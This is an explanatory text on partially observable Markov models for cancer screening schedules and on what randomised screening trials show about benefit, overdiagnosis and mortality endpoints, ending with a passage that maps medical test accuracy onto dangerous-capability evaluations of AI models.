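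*Markov Decision Processes for Screening and Treatment of Chronic Diseases* (2015), a book chapter, models the treatment of type 2 diabetes as a Markov decision process. Doctors can measure a diabetic patient's blood sugar and blood pressure, so they know the patient's state well enough to act on it. The chapter's other main example, screening for prostate cancer, requires a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) because the patient's state is hidden.

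In a POMDP, the doctor doesn't know whether the patient is healthy or has a hidden cancer. She can wait, test or treat, and each action brings an observation, such as a test result or, in a year of waiting, a lump that the patient notices himself. The reward is the QALYs he lives that year, minus any loss from the test. The doctor bases her choice on her belief, which is the probability of each hidden state given everything she has done and observed so far. It is the pre-test probability of the earlier sections, carried forward from year to year. After each observation *o*, she updates it:

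new *b*(*s*′) = (the sum over *s* of *b*(*s*) × Z(*o* | *s*, *a*) × P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*)) / N

Here *b*(*s*) is the current probability of hidden state *s*, and Z(*o* | *s*, *a*) is the probability of observing *o* if the true state is *s* and the doctor takes action *a*. P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) is the probability of moving from *s* to *s*′ by next year, given action *a*. N is the sum of the numerators for all the hidden states, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The first two factors apply Bayes' rule, and the third accounts for how the disease may change over the year.

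Suppose a person who had a 5% chance of having a hidden condition before testing gets a negative result on the running example's test, which has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95. The chance of being ill and testing negative was 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, and the chance of being healthy and testing negative was 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025. The probability that the person has the condition is now 0.005/0.9075, or 0.55%. This probability rises over time because a healthy person may fall ill. If the policy is to test again when it passes 5%, the next test is due after five years if 1% of healthy people fall ill each year, and after three years if 2% do. The same arithmetic gives a retesting interval for anything that can change between tests, including an AI model still in training.

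Going without symptoms between tests is also evidence against illness. In the last section's example, a quarter of hidden cases developed symptoms each year, so someone who still has no symptoms after several years is less likely to be ill than the incidence alone would suggest.

| Years since the negative test | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% fall ill each year, no symptoms possible | 0.6% | 1.5% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 4.5% | 5.4% |
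| 2% fall ill each year, no symptoms possible | 0.6% | 2.5% | 4.5% | 6.4% | 8.3% | 10.1% |
| 1% fall ill, a quarter of cases develop symptoms each year | 0.6% | 1.4% | 2.1% | 2.5% | 2.9% | 3.2% |
| 2% fall ill, a quarter of cases develop symptoms each year | 0.6% | 2.4% | 3.8% | 4.8% | 5.6% | 6.2% |

In the last row, the wait for the next test is four years instead of three. In the row above it, the probability levels off at 4%, below the 5% threshold, so a person without symptoms would never be tested again. Whether that is a good policy depends on whether 5% is the right threshold, which the belief update doesn't determine.

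### Working backwards

The threshold comes from the Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

V*t*(*b*) = the maximum over *a* of [R(*b*, *a*) + λ × the sum over *o* of P(*o* | *b*, *a*) × V*t*+1(*b*′)]

V*t*(*b*) is the most QALYs that a person with belief *b* can expect from year *t* onwards. R(*b*, *a*) is the expected reward this year from action *a*, P(*o* | *b*, *a*) is the probability of observing *o*, and *b*′ is the updated belief. λ is the yearly discount factor (1/1.03 at a 3% discount rate). The equation defines each year's value in terms of the next, so analysts start with the final year, which has no later year to consider, and work back to the present.

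A two-year example is enough to show the method. As in the running example, finding a case gains 1 QALY, a false positive loses 0.05 and the test costs 0.002. Each year 1% of healthy people fall ill, and a quarter of hidden cases develop symptoms, after which early treatment is no longer possible. Everyone who tests positive gets treatment and leaves the programme.

The second year is the last chance to test, so the threshold is 0.5%, as for a single test, and everyone's probability of having the condition is above that by then. In the first year, suppose that 1% of 10,000 people have the condition. Testing in both years finds about 181 cases and gains 95 QALYs. Testing only in the second year finds about 157 cases but gains 112 QALYs, because it avoids the cost and false positives of one round of tests. By the formulas for a single test, testing at once would be worthwhile, since it gains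 45 QALYs compared with never testing. But when people can also be tested in the second year, testing in the first is worthwhile only if the probability is above 1.6%, more than three times the threshold for a single test.

### Why the best policy is often a threshold

In this example, the value of each first-year option rises linearly with the probability *p*. Waiting is worth 0.0045 + 0.669*p* QALY, and testing is worth 0.966*p* − 0.0002 QALY. The value of testing rises faster because only people who are already ill lose anything by waiting. The two values are equal at *p* = 1.6%, and the best policy is to test anyone above that probability.

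When planning covers more years, the best follow-up also depends on *p*. The value of each complete plan is still a straight line in *p*, but the value of testing now is the highest of many such lines at each *p*, and so is the value of waiting. These two curves can cross more than once. Roughly speaking, they cross only once if sicker patients are more likely to test positive, are more likely to get worse, and have more to gain from testing now. It is then best to test as soon as *p* passes a threshold, which usually changes with age.

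These conditions can fail. If the probability of disease is high enough, treating without a test is better, so testing is best only within a range of probabilities. A disease with several hidden stages also has no single probability to compare with a threshold. Suppose one smoker has a 3% chance of early lung cancer and another has a 3% chance of advanced cancer that treatment can't help. A scan is worth more to the first smoker, even though both have the same total risk and the second is in worse health.

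### Mammograms based on past results

*A POMDP Approach to Personalize Mammography Screening Decisions* (Ayer, Alagoz and Stout, 2012) uses a POMDP to decide when each woman should have her next mammogram. In the model, women can also find tumours themselves, and both the disease and the accuracy of mammograms vary with age. The transition probabilities come from a validated microsimulation. Compared with existing guidelines, the personalized schedules gained more QALYs with significantly fewer mammograms and false positives. *Tailored breast cancer screening model developed* (Taylor, 2012), a university news article, explains that several negative results in a row can lower a woman's risk so much that her doctor might not recommend another mammogram for several years.

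*A multi-objective constrained partially observable Markov decision process model for breast cancer* (Helmeczi, Kavaklioglu and colleagues, 2022) gives figures for women at average risk, who start at age 40 with a 0.16% chance of in situ cancer and a 0.3% chance of invasive cancer. Each year until she is 100, a woman can wait or have a mammogram ($134), a mammogram with ultrasound ($243) or a mammogram with MRI ($1,752). The model deducts half a day, one day and two and a half days of healthy life for these tests, respectively, and another four weeks for a false positive. It can also limit average lifetime spending on the tests. Helmeczi and colleagues looked for the policy that gains the most QALYs, the one with the lowest risk of death from breast cancer, and a compromise between the two. They simulated 100,000 women under each policy.

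| Aim and budget | Average cost | QALYs | Risk of dying of breast cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most QALYs, $350 | $304 | 40.21 | 4.94% |
| Most QALYs, $850 | $732 | 40.24 | 4.70% |
| Most QALYs, $1,700 | $1,762 | 40.25 | 4.55% |
| Most QALYs, no limit | $2,235 | 40.25 | 4.50% |
| Compromise, no limit | $3,753 | 40.22 | 4.08% |
| Lowest risk of death, no limit | $54,810 | 39.88 | 3.96% |

A few well-timed mammograms provide most of the benefit. On these rounded figures, raising the budget from $350 to $850 costs about $14,000 per extra QALY, and the next increase costs about $100,000 per extra QALY. With $850, a woman whose results are all negative has three mammograms in her life. They are at ages 51, 60 and 64 if the aim is to maximize QALYs, but the last is at 73 if the aim is to avoid death from breast cancer. At 73 the disease is more common and the test is more sensitive, but she has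 fewer years left to gain.

The $850 policies also gained more QALYs than any of the three fixed schedules, including yearly mammograms. Yearly mammograms cost about two and a half times the $1,700 budget and lowered the risk of death by only another 0.25 percentage points. Women at high risk, who are two to four times as likely to develop breast cancer, benefit more from frequent tests. For them, a $350 budget was too small to match the fixed schedules.

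The policy with the lowest risk of death uses MRI in almost every year. Compared with the compromise, it lowers the risk by 0.12 percentage points, but costs about $51,000 more and takes away four months of healthy life. Since QALYs already include the years that women lose to breast cancer, the compromise counts those deaths twice. That is reasonable if women fear dying of cancer more than QALYs reflect. But Helmeczi and colleagues chose the compromise's weights because the results differed noticeably from both extremes, so the weights are not evidence of what women want.

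The threshold rule may also not be optimal under a limited budget. If there is money to test only half of the women at some age and level of risk, the best policy may be to pick that half at random. Few doctors would accept this, so Helmeczi and colleagues describe extra constraints that require the same action for all women of the same age and level of risk.

As expected, these schedules beat fixed ones. A guideline is one of the policies a POMDP can choose from, so the best policy can't do worse than the guideline in the same model, apart from approximation errors. The studies show how large the gain is if the model is right, but they can't show that the model is right.

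### Lung scans when the rates are uncertain

The standard method treats the transition probabilities as known, although nobody can follow untreated hidden tumours to measure them. In *Robust POMDP Framework for Lung Cancer Screening Problems*, Li, Toumazis and Xiang (2026) look for policies that still work if the probabilities are wrong. They start from ENGAGE, a 2021 POMDP for deciding each year from age 50 to 100 whether a current or former smoker should have a low-dose CT scan. The hidden states are no cancer, early cancer and advanced cancer. In a year without a scan, the observation is whether the person coughs up blood. Cancer risk comes from a published prediction model, progression rates from a simulation, and smoking histories from a simulation based on national surveys.

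Li and colleagues let the cancer probabilities vary within a set distance of the estimates. The distance is the sum of the absolute changes in the probabilities of each possible move from a state, including staying in the same state. If an estimated 25% of hidden cases progress each year, a distance of 0.2 allows anything from 15% to 35%. In the Bellman equation, they replace the future value of each action with its lowest value over all the permitted probabilities. The robust policy does best in this worst case.

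To compare the robust policy with ENGAGE, they randomly altered the cancer rates 300 times and simulated 100,000 heavy smokers under both policies each time. The table shows the difference the robust policy made at a distance of 1.7, where it gained the most QALYs in the main comparison.

| Group and size of the alterations | Extra scans per person | Extra false positives per 100,000 people | Change in lung cancer deaths per 100,000 people |
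|---|---|---|---|
| Women, moderate | 0.015 | 81 | −10 |
| Women, severe | 0.52 | 3,966 | −38 |
| Men, moderate | 0.75 | 5,667 | −12 |
| Men, severe | 0.33 | 2,501 | −26 |

Planning for the worst case mostly leads to more scans, because missing a cancer does more harm if it may spread quickly. With moderate alterations, nearly all of the extra scans for men are between the ages of 50 and 59. But at a distance of 0.1, men had fewer scans and false positives, and slightly more of them died of lung cancer. Li and colleagues don't explain this result.

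The reported gain in QALYs is hard to believe. For women with moderate alterations, it is 0.039 QALY each, or about 3,900 per 100,000 women. The policy prevents only about 10 deaths among those 100,000, so each prevented death would have to account for 390 QALYs. The gain is also as large when the researchers barely alter the rates. An optimal standard policy would be almost impossible to beat in that case, so most of the gain probably comes from a flaw in the standard policy or in the simulation. The effects on scans and deaths are more plausible.

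The worst case is also extreme. The maximum distance between two sets of probabilities is 2, and a distance of 1.7 allows 85% of the probability to move, for example from staying healthy to dying within the year. The method picks the worst case separately for each action, so a tumour may grow at a different rate in a year with a scan than in a year without one. A smaller distance based on the statistical error in the estimates would be easier to defend, and Li and colleagues list calibration from data as future work.

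For heavy smokers, personalized timing changes little at first. Under ENGAGE, women have 9.8 scans in the ten years from age 50 to 59, which is almost the yearly schedule that US guidelines recommend. Over a lifetime they have 28 scans and an average of two false positives.

### Misses that repeat

The belief update assumes that the errors of repeated tests are independent given the true state. But if a tumour is hard to see because of its location or dense breast tissue, next year's mammogram may miss it for the same reason.

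Suppose the person with a 5% chance of disease has three negative results in quick succession. If the errors are independent, the probability falls to 0.006%. But if the test always finds 90% of cases and never finds the other 10%, its sensitivity is still 0.90, and the second and third negatives provide almost no information about the cases that the first one missed. The true probability is then 0.61%, a hundred times higher. A doctor who relied on the standard update, which assumes independence, would wait far too long before the next test, and repeating the same test wouldn't correct the mistake.

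Li and colleagues' robust approach doesn't help here because it keeps the accuracy of the scan fixed. A better solution is to add a hidden state for cases that the test can't detect. The estimated probability of that state stays high after repeated negatives, which makes a different type of test more attractive. Helmeczi and colleagues found little use for MRI and ultrasound, but their model has no such state, so they may have undervalued these tests for women with dense breasts. They suggest adding breast density in future work, and say that computing power limited them to three health states.

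### Can anyone compute and follow these policies?

An optimal testing schedule is hard to compute because a belief can take infinitely many values. Helmeczi and colleagues calculate the value of each action at a grid of beliefs and interpolate between them. Increasing the grid from 51 points to 939 made one of their methods more than 900 times slower but raised the estimate only from 40.244 to 40.252 QALYs, or three days. So a coarse grid can be good enough for a small model, although the approximation let some policies with a $1,700 budget cost as much as $1,903. Each added hidden state multiplies the number of grid points needed. Ahuja's *DPSCREEN* instead constructs a policy that is nearly optimal and quick to compute. On a large set of breast cancer data, it used 28 to 68% fewer screens than existing clinical policies with the same expected delay in detection.

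Poor data are a more serious problem than slow computers. *Optimization of Sequential Decision Making for Chronic Diseases* (2018), a tutorial on these methods, emphasizes the difficulty of using routine medical records and the uncertainty about model inputs. Records show who tested positive and when, but seldom whether someone who tested negative had a tumour. In the example above, doubling the incidence shortens the interval from five years to three. Still, small errors in timing may not matter much. For women at average risk, the three-mammogram schedule is part of a policy that comes within about 0.01 QALY of the best policy with no budget limit.

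The policies can also be hard to follow. With no budget limit, a high-risk woman whose results are all negative would have tests at ages 40, 41, 43, 45, 47, 48, 50, 52, 54, 55 and 57, then every year from 59 to 71. The tests from 41 to 48 would include an ultrasound. This schedule would be hard to remember, and a leaflet couldn't cover all the others that would apply after a positive result. But she may not need to know the schedule, because a computer can tell her after each test when to come back. Taylor reports that Alagoz suggested a single risk figure would make the advice easier to discuss. Analysts can also restrict the search to simple rules, such as one threshold for each age, and measure how many QALYs this loses.

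Even a simple schedule may fail if people don't keep to it. *Designing Risk-Tailored Breast Cancer Screening Policies Considering Imperfect Adherence* (Ayer, Alagoz and colleagues, 2010) points out that missed appointments can change the benefit of a screening strategy and that studies rarely consider them. *Stochastic Modeling to Personalize Disease Screening Decisions* (2023), a recorded talk, describes how to include them in a POMDP. The belief update already handles part of the problem. If a woman misses a test, her probability of disease keeps rising, and the model can recalculate the best date for the next one. If the model also includes the chance that she will miss appointments, it may schedule her tests earlier, so that one missed test does less harm.

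## Do screening programmes deliver the benefit that models predict?

Screening models depend on an estimate of how much people gain from early treatment. People whose cancer is found by screening usually live longer after diagnosis than people who go to a doctor with symptoms, but they would do so even if early treatment were useless. To measure the real gain, researchers have to compare deaths among everyone offered screening with deaths in a similar group without it. The gain has often been smaller than the models predicted, and sometimes there was none.

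### Why survival after diagnosis misleads

Suppose a man's lung cancer will cause symptoms at 67 and kill him at 70, whatever doctors do. Without screening, he lives three years after diagnosis. If a scan finds the tumour when he is 62, he lives eight years after diagnosis and counts as a five-year survivor, but he still dies at 70. The five extra years are the lead time, and counting them as a benefit is lead-time bias.

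Slow-growing tumours also spend longer in the stage when only a test can find them, so screening finds a disproportionate number of them, an effect called length bias. In the earlier example of a mixed disease, half of all cases stayed hidden for an average of two years and half for six, so three-quarters of the hidden cases at any moment are slow ones. Suppose that 80% of people with slow tumours and 20% of people with fast ones survive for five years, regardless of when doctors find the disease. Five-year survival is then 50% across all cases but 65% among those found by a single round of screening.

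Overdiagnosis is the detection of a tumour that would never have caused harm, because it grows so slowly or the patient is so old. If 1,000 people develop a cancer and 600 die of it within five years, five-year survival is 40%. If screening also finds 1,000 harmless tumours, five-year survival rises to 70%, even though the same 600 people die.

The Mayo Lung Project, an American trial that began in 1971, offered frequent chest X-rays and sputum tests to half of about 9,200 male smokers. Doctors found 206 lung cancers in the screened group and 160 in the other group. Five-year survival was about twice as high in the screened group, yet 122 of its members died of lung cancer, compared with 115 in the other group.

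### What a mortality trial measures

A randomised trial avoids these biases by counting deaths from the disease among everyone assigned to each group, starting on the day of assignment. The date of diagnosis doesn't affect this count, and harmless tumours affect it only if their treatment kills someone.

Counting everyone invited to screening includes people who never attend, which dilutes the effect. The European Randomised Study of Screening for Prostate Cancer (ERSPC) offered men a blood test for prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a protein whose level prostate tumours often raise. Roobol, de Vos and colleagues (2025), in *European Study of Prostate Cancer Screening*, report 13% fewer prostate cancer deaths among the men invited than in the control group after a median follow-up of 23 years. Leenen, Mulder and colleagues (2026), in *Prostate Cancer Mortality in Men not Attending a Population-based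 Screening Program*, looked separately at the 17% of invited men who never attended, and found that men who attended at least once had a prostate cancer death rate 23% lower than the control group's over 20 years.

The 23% reduction among the men who attended overstates the effect of screening. The men who never attended had a death rate 39% higher than the control group's, although neither group had organised screening. Leenen and colleagues suggest that the men who never attended were poorer, less healthy and less likely to see a doctor. Presumably about 17% of the control group would also have ignored an invitation. If those men had the same high risk, the other controls had about 92% of the group's average risk. Compared with these other controls, the men who attended had a relative risk of 0.77/0.92, or 0.84. By this rough correction, screening lowered their risk by about 16%.

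Dilution also occurs when people in the control group get tested elsewhere. In the American Prostate, Lung, Colorectal and Ovarian trial (PLCO), PSA testing did not reduce deaths, but *Is it time for Canada to revisit its approach* reports that up to 90% of the control group had at least one PSA test during the study. PLCO therefore compared two heavily tested groups. According to *Overview of Performance Indicators of Prostate Cancer Screening Trials*, only 45% of the men in PLCO's screening group who needed a biopsy had one, compared with 86% in ERSPC. In CAP, a British trial of a single PSA test, only 34% of invited men had the test.

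*The Benefits and Harms of Screening for Prostate Cancer in Adults* combines the three trials and finds about 1 fewer death per 1,000 men invited. That average is hard to use because the trials differed so much in what the two groups actually received.

Follow-up can also be too short. After nine years of ERSPC, 1,410 men had to be screened to prevent one death, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. Roobol and colleagues put the number invited at 628 after 16 years and 456 after 23. But the results of a long trial may reflect treatments that are no longer used, which Ben Lamb, a urologist quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to 23 year follow up data*, calls a paradox of long-term studies. Better treatment for advanced disease lowers B, the benefit of finding a case early, while gentler treatment for early disease lowers H. An old trial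 can therefore overstate or understate the current value of screening.

### What decided the results

The table shows how many deaths from the target disease each of five screening programmes prevented. NLST and NELSON tested CT scans of the lungs, and UKCTOCS tested screening for ovarian cancer. The neuroblastoma programme compared German states with and without screening, and the other four were randomised trials.

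| Programme | People compared | Follow-up | Deaths from the disease prevented per 10,000 people offered screening | What decided the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLST | 53,454 | 6.5 years | 33 | Large B, high prevalence |
| NELSON (men) | 13,195 | 10 years | 75 | Large B, high prevalence, few false positives |
| ERSPC | 162,236 | 23 years | 22 | Small average B, and harm from treating harmless cancers |
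| UKCTOCS (blood test first) | about 152,000 | 16 years | 3, within chance | B close to zero |
| German neuroblastoma programme | 4.7 million | Several years | 0 | B close to zero, and harm from treating harmless tumours |

NLST, the American National Lung Screening Trial, offered current and former heavy smokers aged 55 to 74 a scan each year for three years, and gave the control group chest X-rays. About a quarter of the scans were positive, and 96% of those positives were false. The scans still prevented deaths, because surgeons can often cure a small lung tumour but seldom a large one. In the terms used earlier, B was therefore large, and H was small because most people with a false positive needed only another scan.

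The benefit of screening also depended on prevalence. In 2013 Stephanie Kovalchik and colleagues divided NLST's participants into five groups by their predicted risk of dying of lung cancer. Preventing one death required screening 161 people in the highest-risk group and 5,276 in the lowest, even though everyone in the trial had smoked heavily.

NELSON, a Dutch and Belgian trial, reduced false alarms by measuring the volume of each nodule and rescanning doubtful ones after a few months to check for growth. Only about 2% of scans led to a referral, and more than 40% of the people referred had cancer. The absolute effect was larger than in NLST, perhaps because the control group had no screening and follow-up was longer.

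### Earlier detection without fewer deaths

UKCTOCS, the UK Collaborative Trial of Ovarian Cancer Screening, divided 202,562 women into three groups. One group had a yearly blood test for the protein CA125, with ultrasound if the pattern of results looked suspicious. Another had yearly ultrasound, and the third, which included half of the women, had no screening. The blood test rarely led to unnecessary surgery (about 14 times per 10,000 screens). It also found cancers earlier. Compared with no screening, there were 47% more cases at stage I, the earliest stage, and 25% fewer at stage IV, when the cancer has spread to distant organs.

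About 58 women per 10,000 died of ovarian cancer in the blood-test group and 61 in the unscreened group, a small difference that chance could easily explain. Most likely, the women diagnosed earlier gained too little time for treatment to change the outcome, or had slower-growing cancers that doctors could have treated later. A model that assumed these women had the usual survival of stage I patients would have predicted many lives saved.

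Screening for neuroblastoma, a childhood cancer of nerve tissue, did not deliver the expected benefit. A simple test can detect the disease from substances in an infant's urine. Japan began screening all infants in the 1980s, and nearly all the children with tumours found this way survived. Quebec then offered the test at three weeks and six months to the 477,000 children born there over five years. Doctors diagnosed about twice as many cases as expected, but the death rate from the disease was no lower than in comparable places without screening, such as Ontario.

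Six German states offered screening for neuroblastoma, a childhood cancer, at about one year of age. The disease killed 1.3 per 100,000 screened children, compared with 1.2 per 100,000 in the states without screening. Of the 149 children whose tumours were found by screening, 3 died, compared with 14 of the 55 whose tumours it missed. That difference doesn't show that screening saved lives, because many tumours in infants disappear without treatment and the dangerous ones often appear later. The German researchers estimated that screening had overdiagnosed about 7 children per 100,000, or roughly 100 of the 149. Some of these children had unnecessary surgery or chemotherapy. Japan stopped its screening programme in 2004.

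### A blood test for many cancers

The Galleri test looks for chemical marks on fragments of tumour DNA in the blood and predicts which organ the tumour is in. *Impact of Multi-Cancer Early Detection Test on Late-Stage Cancer Diagnosis* (Sasieni, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) reports the NHS-Galleri trial, which randomly divided 142,250 people aged 50 to 77 in England into two groups. Everyone could give blood at three yearly visits, but the laboratory tested only one group's samples and stored the other's. GRAIL, which makes the test, paid for the trial.

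The problem was low sensitivity rather than false positives. *Performance of a multi-cancer early detection test* (Neal, Dolly and colleagues, 2026) reports that specificity was 99.55% over the three rounds and that 52% of people with a positive result had cancer. The test was positive in 37% of people diagnosed with cancer within a year of the first sample, and in 27% in each of the later rounds. For 12 cancer types that cause most cancer deaths, sensitivity was higher, at 63% in the first round and about 50% in later rounds.

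The main aim was to reduce diagnoses of those 12 types at stages III and IV. The simulation used to plan the trial projected a fall of about 20%, but 706 people in the tested group had such a diagnosis, compared with 688 in the control group. The rate was 3% higher in the tested group, with a 95% confidence interval from 8% lower to 14% higher.

Other models had predicted benefits at least as large. *Clinical Significance of a Multicancer Screening Trial With Stage-Based End Points* simulated the same trial and predicted a fall of 6 to 23%. Only the bottom of that range fits the result. *Assessment of the impact of multi-cancer early detection test screening intervals* (Sasieni, Clarke and colleagues, 2025) used an earlier model to compare yearly testing with testing every two years. Particle.news' *Annual Blood Test Could Halve Advanced Cancer Diagnoses, NHS Trials Show* gives the forecast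 for yearly testing as 49% fewer late-stage diagnoses and 21% fewer deaths within five years.

Sasieni and colleagues explain that when they planned the trial, there was little evidence about how long cancers stay hidden or how early they release detectable DNA. Their simplified assumptions predicted a larger and faster shift than actually occurred. The rate of progression was also the most important input in the two-interval example, and the hardest to observe.

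The trial's supporters point to stage IV diagnoses, which were 14% lower overall in the tested group. The reduction grew from 9% in the first round to 26% in the third. Stage III diagnoses rose from 287 to 360, mostly because of the first round. If many of those people would otherwise have seen a doctor a year or two later at stage IV, the test helped them, but the combined count does not show it. Diagnoses after an emergency hospital visit also fell, by 21%.

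This reading is plausible but unproven. On the trial's website, NHS-Galleri, one of its leaders describes a reduction of more than 20% in stage IV cancers as a prespecified result, but that figure is for the later rounds. The interval around the overall reduction of 14% just reaches no effect, and the analysis plan allowed no formal test of it once the trial had failed to meet its main aim. UKCTOCS is also a reason for caution. In 2016 its researchers reported about 20% fewer deaths after excluding women who already had cancer at the start, but longer follow-up did not confirm this. The trial's 25% fall in stage IV disease saved few if any lives.

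Whether the Galleri test is ready for population screening is an "unambiguous 'no'", according to an editorial published with the trial results (quoted in Levin-Scherz, 2026, *Grail multicancer early detection test did not significantly reduce Stage III*). The researchers will repeat the main analysis with 12 more months of data and examine cancer deaths three and six years after the last visits. B is unknown until then, and the trial is too small to measure a modest effect on deaths.

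### Prostate cancer and active surveillance

PSA testing prevents deaths but also leads to many unnecessary diagnoses. Per 10,000 men invited, ERSPC's results amount to 22 deaths prevented and about 264 additional prostate cancer diagnoses, or 12 for each death prevented. In the 1990s, most of these additional men would have had surgery or radiotherapy, which often cause impotence, incontinence or bowel problems.

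Many men with a low-risk prostate tumour now choose active surveillance instead of immediate treatment. They have regular PSA tests, scans and sometimes biopsies, and doctors treat them only if the cancer seems to be progressing. In an American registry, the share of low-risk patients who chose surveillance rose from 27% in 2014 to 60% in 2021.

The best evidence that waiting is safe comes from ProtecT, a British trial in which 1,643 men with cancers found by PSA testing agreed to random assignment. After 15 years, 3.1% of the men assigned to monitoring had died of prostate cancer, compared with 2.2% after surgery and 2.9% after radiotherapy, differences that chance could explain. More cancers spread under monitoring, with 9.4% of men developing metastases, about twice the share in either of the other groups. By then 61% of the monitored men had had surgery or radiotherapy, so monitoring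 postponed the side effects of treatment for many men and avoided them for the rest.

A rough calculation shows how this affects the value of the test. Suppose each prevented death adds 8 QALYs, and immediate treatment takes 0.05 QALY a year from each additional man for 15 years, or 0.75 QALY in total. Both figures are invented, though the first is close to the years of life gained in published models. The 22 prevented deaths then add 176 QALYs, while treating all 264 additional men immediately loses 198, a net loss of 22. If surveillance halves the harm, the loss is 99 QALYs and the programme has a net gain of 77.

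Surveillance would be no worse than treating everyone at once even if it prevented only 10 deaths instead of 22. The calculation leaves out biopsies, worry and the earlier diagnosis of men who would have been diagnosed anyway, all of which count against the programme.

In 2012, Eveline Heijnsdijk and colleagues used ERSPC data to predict the effects of yearly PSA tests from age 55 to 69. Per 1,000 men, they predicted 9 fewer prostate cancer deaths over a lifetime and a gain of 56 QALYs, but the QALY result ranged from a loss of 21 to a gain of 97 depending on how much they assumed the side effects bother men. The predicted reduction in deaths is about four times what ERSPC has measured so far. Part of the difference is due to the model's more frequent tests and lifelong follow-up, so the trial doesn't refute the prediction, but nobody has tested it.

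Doctors can also avoid finding harmless tumours. In the Swedish Göteborg-2 trial, men with a raised PSA level had a biopsy only of areas that looked suspicious on an MRI scan, and the share of men diagnosed with a low-risk cancer fell by half. Derek Rosario, a urologist quoted by the Science Media Centre, cautions that no data yet show that MRI screening prevents as many deaths as ERSPC's method. A new British trial, TRANSFORM, will compare modern approaches to screening.

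### How many cases are overdiagnosed?

Nobody can tell which patients were overdiagnosed, because doctors treat or watch them all. Researchers estimate the number from the excess of cases in the screened group, and the estimate depends heavily on when they count. Screening brings diagnoses forward, so there is an excess at first even if every tumour is dangerous. The excess shrinks as symptoms lead to diagnoses in the control group.

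According to *Prostate Cancer Screening in Contemporary Era*, 8.2% of the screening group and 4.8% of the control group in ERSPC had been diagnosed with prostate cancer after nine years, a ratio of 1.7. By 23 years, the ratio had fallen to 1.30 as the control group caught up. The number of additional diagnoses per prevented death fell from 48 to 12, partly for this reason and partly because screening had prevented more deaths. In NLST, the excess of lung cancers in the CT group fell from 120 to about 20 with longer follow-up.

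The overdiagnosis rate also depends on the denominator. NLST's early excess of 120 cancers was 18% of those the scans found, but 11% of all lung cancers in the CT group. In 2012, an independent British panel on breast screening put overdiagnosis at 11% of the cancers diagnosed from the start of screening to the end of a woman's life, or 19% of those diagnosed during the screening years.

Estimates of overdiagnosis from breast screening vary widely. Karsten Jørgensen and Peter Gøtzsche compared diagnoses before and after countries introduced programmes and estimated that screening increased the number of women diagnosed by 52%. Other researchers, including the statistician Stephen Duffy, argue that such comparisons wrongly count earlier diagnosis and a rising background rate as overdiagnosis. After adjusting for both, their estimates are mostly below 10%. Critics reply that the adjustments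 depend on assumed lead times, and that a long enough lead time can explain away any excess.

Estimates of overdiagnosis deserve the most weight when they come from trials that follow both groups for decades after screening stops, because these need no assumption about lead time. The control group must also remain unscreened during follow-up, since its own overdiagnosed cases would otherwise make the excess in the screened group look too small. Few trials meet both conditions, and most of those are old. For a decision about screening, a count per 10,000 people invited is more useful than a percentage because it can be used directly in a calculation with B and H. The British panel, for example, estimated 129 overdiagnosed women and 43 prevented deaths per 10,000 women invited for 20 years.

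In NHS-Galleri, 3,637 people in the tested group were diagnosed with cancer, compared with 3,400 in the control group. Sasieni and colleagues think the additional early cancers were probably dangerous ones found sooner. They cite studies in which patients with a positive test survived about as long as other cancer patients. This is weak evidence because case-control studies recruit people who already have a diagnosis, so they include few of the harmless tumours that only the test would find.

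### Should trials count every death?

Some critics, including Vinay Prasad and colleagues in the *BMJ* in 2016, argue that trials should count deaths from all causes. A man who dies of a heart attack after an unnecessary operation has died because of screening, but his death certificate may not mention cancer. Doctors who decide the cause of death can also attribute too many or too few deaths to the cancer. In 2002 William Black and colleagues found that deaths from the disease and deaths from all causes moved in opposite directions in 5 of 12 cancer screening trials.

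By this standard, trials have shown little benefit from screening. In 2023, Michael Bretthauer and colleagues combined long-term trials with 2.1 million participants and found that only sigmoidoscopy, an examination of the lower bowel, clearly lengthened life, by about 110 days on average. Their best estimate for lung CT was similar, at 107 days, but the confidence interval ran from a loss of 286 days to a gain of 430. Rosario notes that about half the men in each group of ERSPC died, with no visible difference between the groups.

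Those who defend using disease-specific mortality reply that a trial would be unlikely to detect a difference in total deaths even if there were one. With half of the men in ERSPC dead, chance could shift the difference in total mortality between the groups by about half a percentage point in either direction, more than twice the 0.22 points by which screening reduced prostate cancer deaths. A trial would need about 1.6 million men to have an 80% chance of detecting a reduction of that size in total deaths.

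Finding no difference in total deaths is therefore poor evidence that screening saves nobody. It is easier to judge whether hidden deaths could cancel the benefit by comparing their likely number with the number of deaths prevented. In ERSPC, screening would have had to kill 22 of the 264 additional men diagnosed, or about 8%, to offset the deaths it prevented. Prostate surgery kills well under 1% of patients, so that many hidden deaths are very unlikely. For the infants screened for neuroblastoma, any benefit was so small that a handful of deaths from treatment could have outweighed it.

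## How accurate and how costly are dangerous-capability evaluations as tests?

Developers of AI models can't measure the accuracy of a dangerous-capability evaluation the way researchers measure that of a mammogram, by giving it to thousands of women and seeing who develops cancer. Developers test a few new models a year, and the event that would prove a negative result wrong is a disaster they are trying to prevent. The available evidence comes mostly from theory and a small number of experiments with human volunteers.

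### Matching the terms

| Medical testing | Testing an AI model |
|---|---|
| Condition | A capability above a level that developers or regulators consider dangerous |
| Pre-test probability | How likely the model is to have the capability, judging by earlier models |
| Test | The evaluation |
| Sensitivity | The chance that the evaluation reveals the capability if the model has it, which depends largely on elicitation |
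| False positive | The model passes a proxy task, such as a written virology exam, but couldn't help anyone cause severe harm |
| Treatment | Mitigation |
| Benefit of treatment (B) | The harm that mitigation prevents if the model is dangerous |
| Harm of treatment (H) | Delay and lost usefulness if the model is not dangerous |
| Cost of the test (T) | Staff, computing, time, and any damage done during the test |

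*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) advises evaluators to start from the decision that the result will inform, and to agree on the danger threshold before they test. It also shows how hard it is to avoid both false positives and false negatives. Suppose evaluators give a model code with a security flaw to see whether it can discover flaws by itself. If the flaw was in its training data, the model may remember the answer, which produces a false positive. If the flaw is newer, the model may look it up online. Cutting off internet access prevents this, but a real attacker would have that access, so the test may miss what the model can do.

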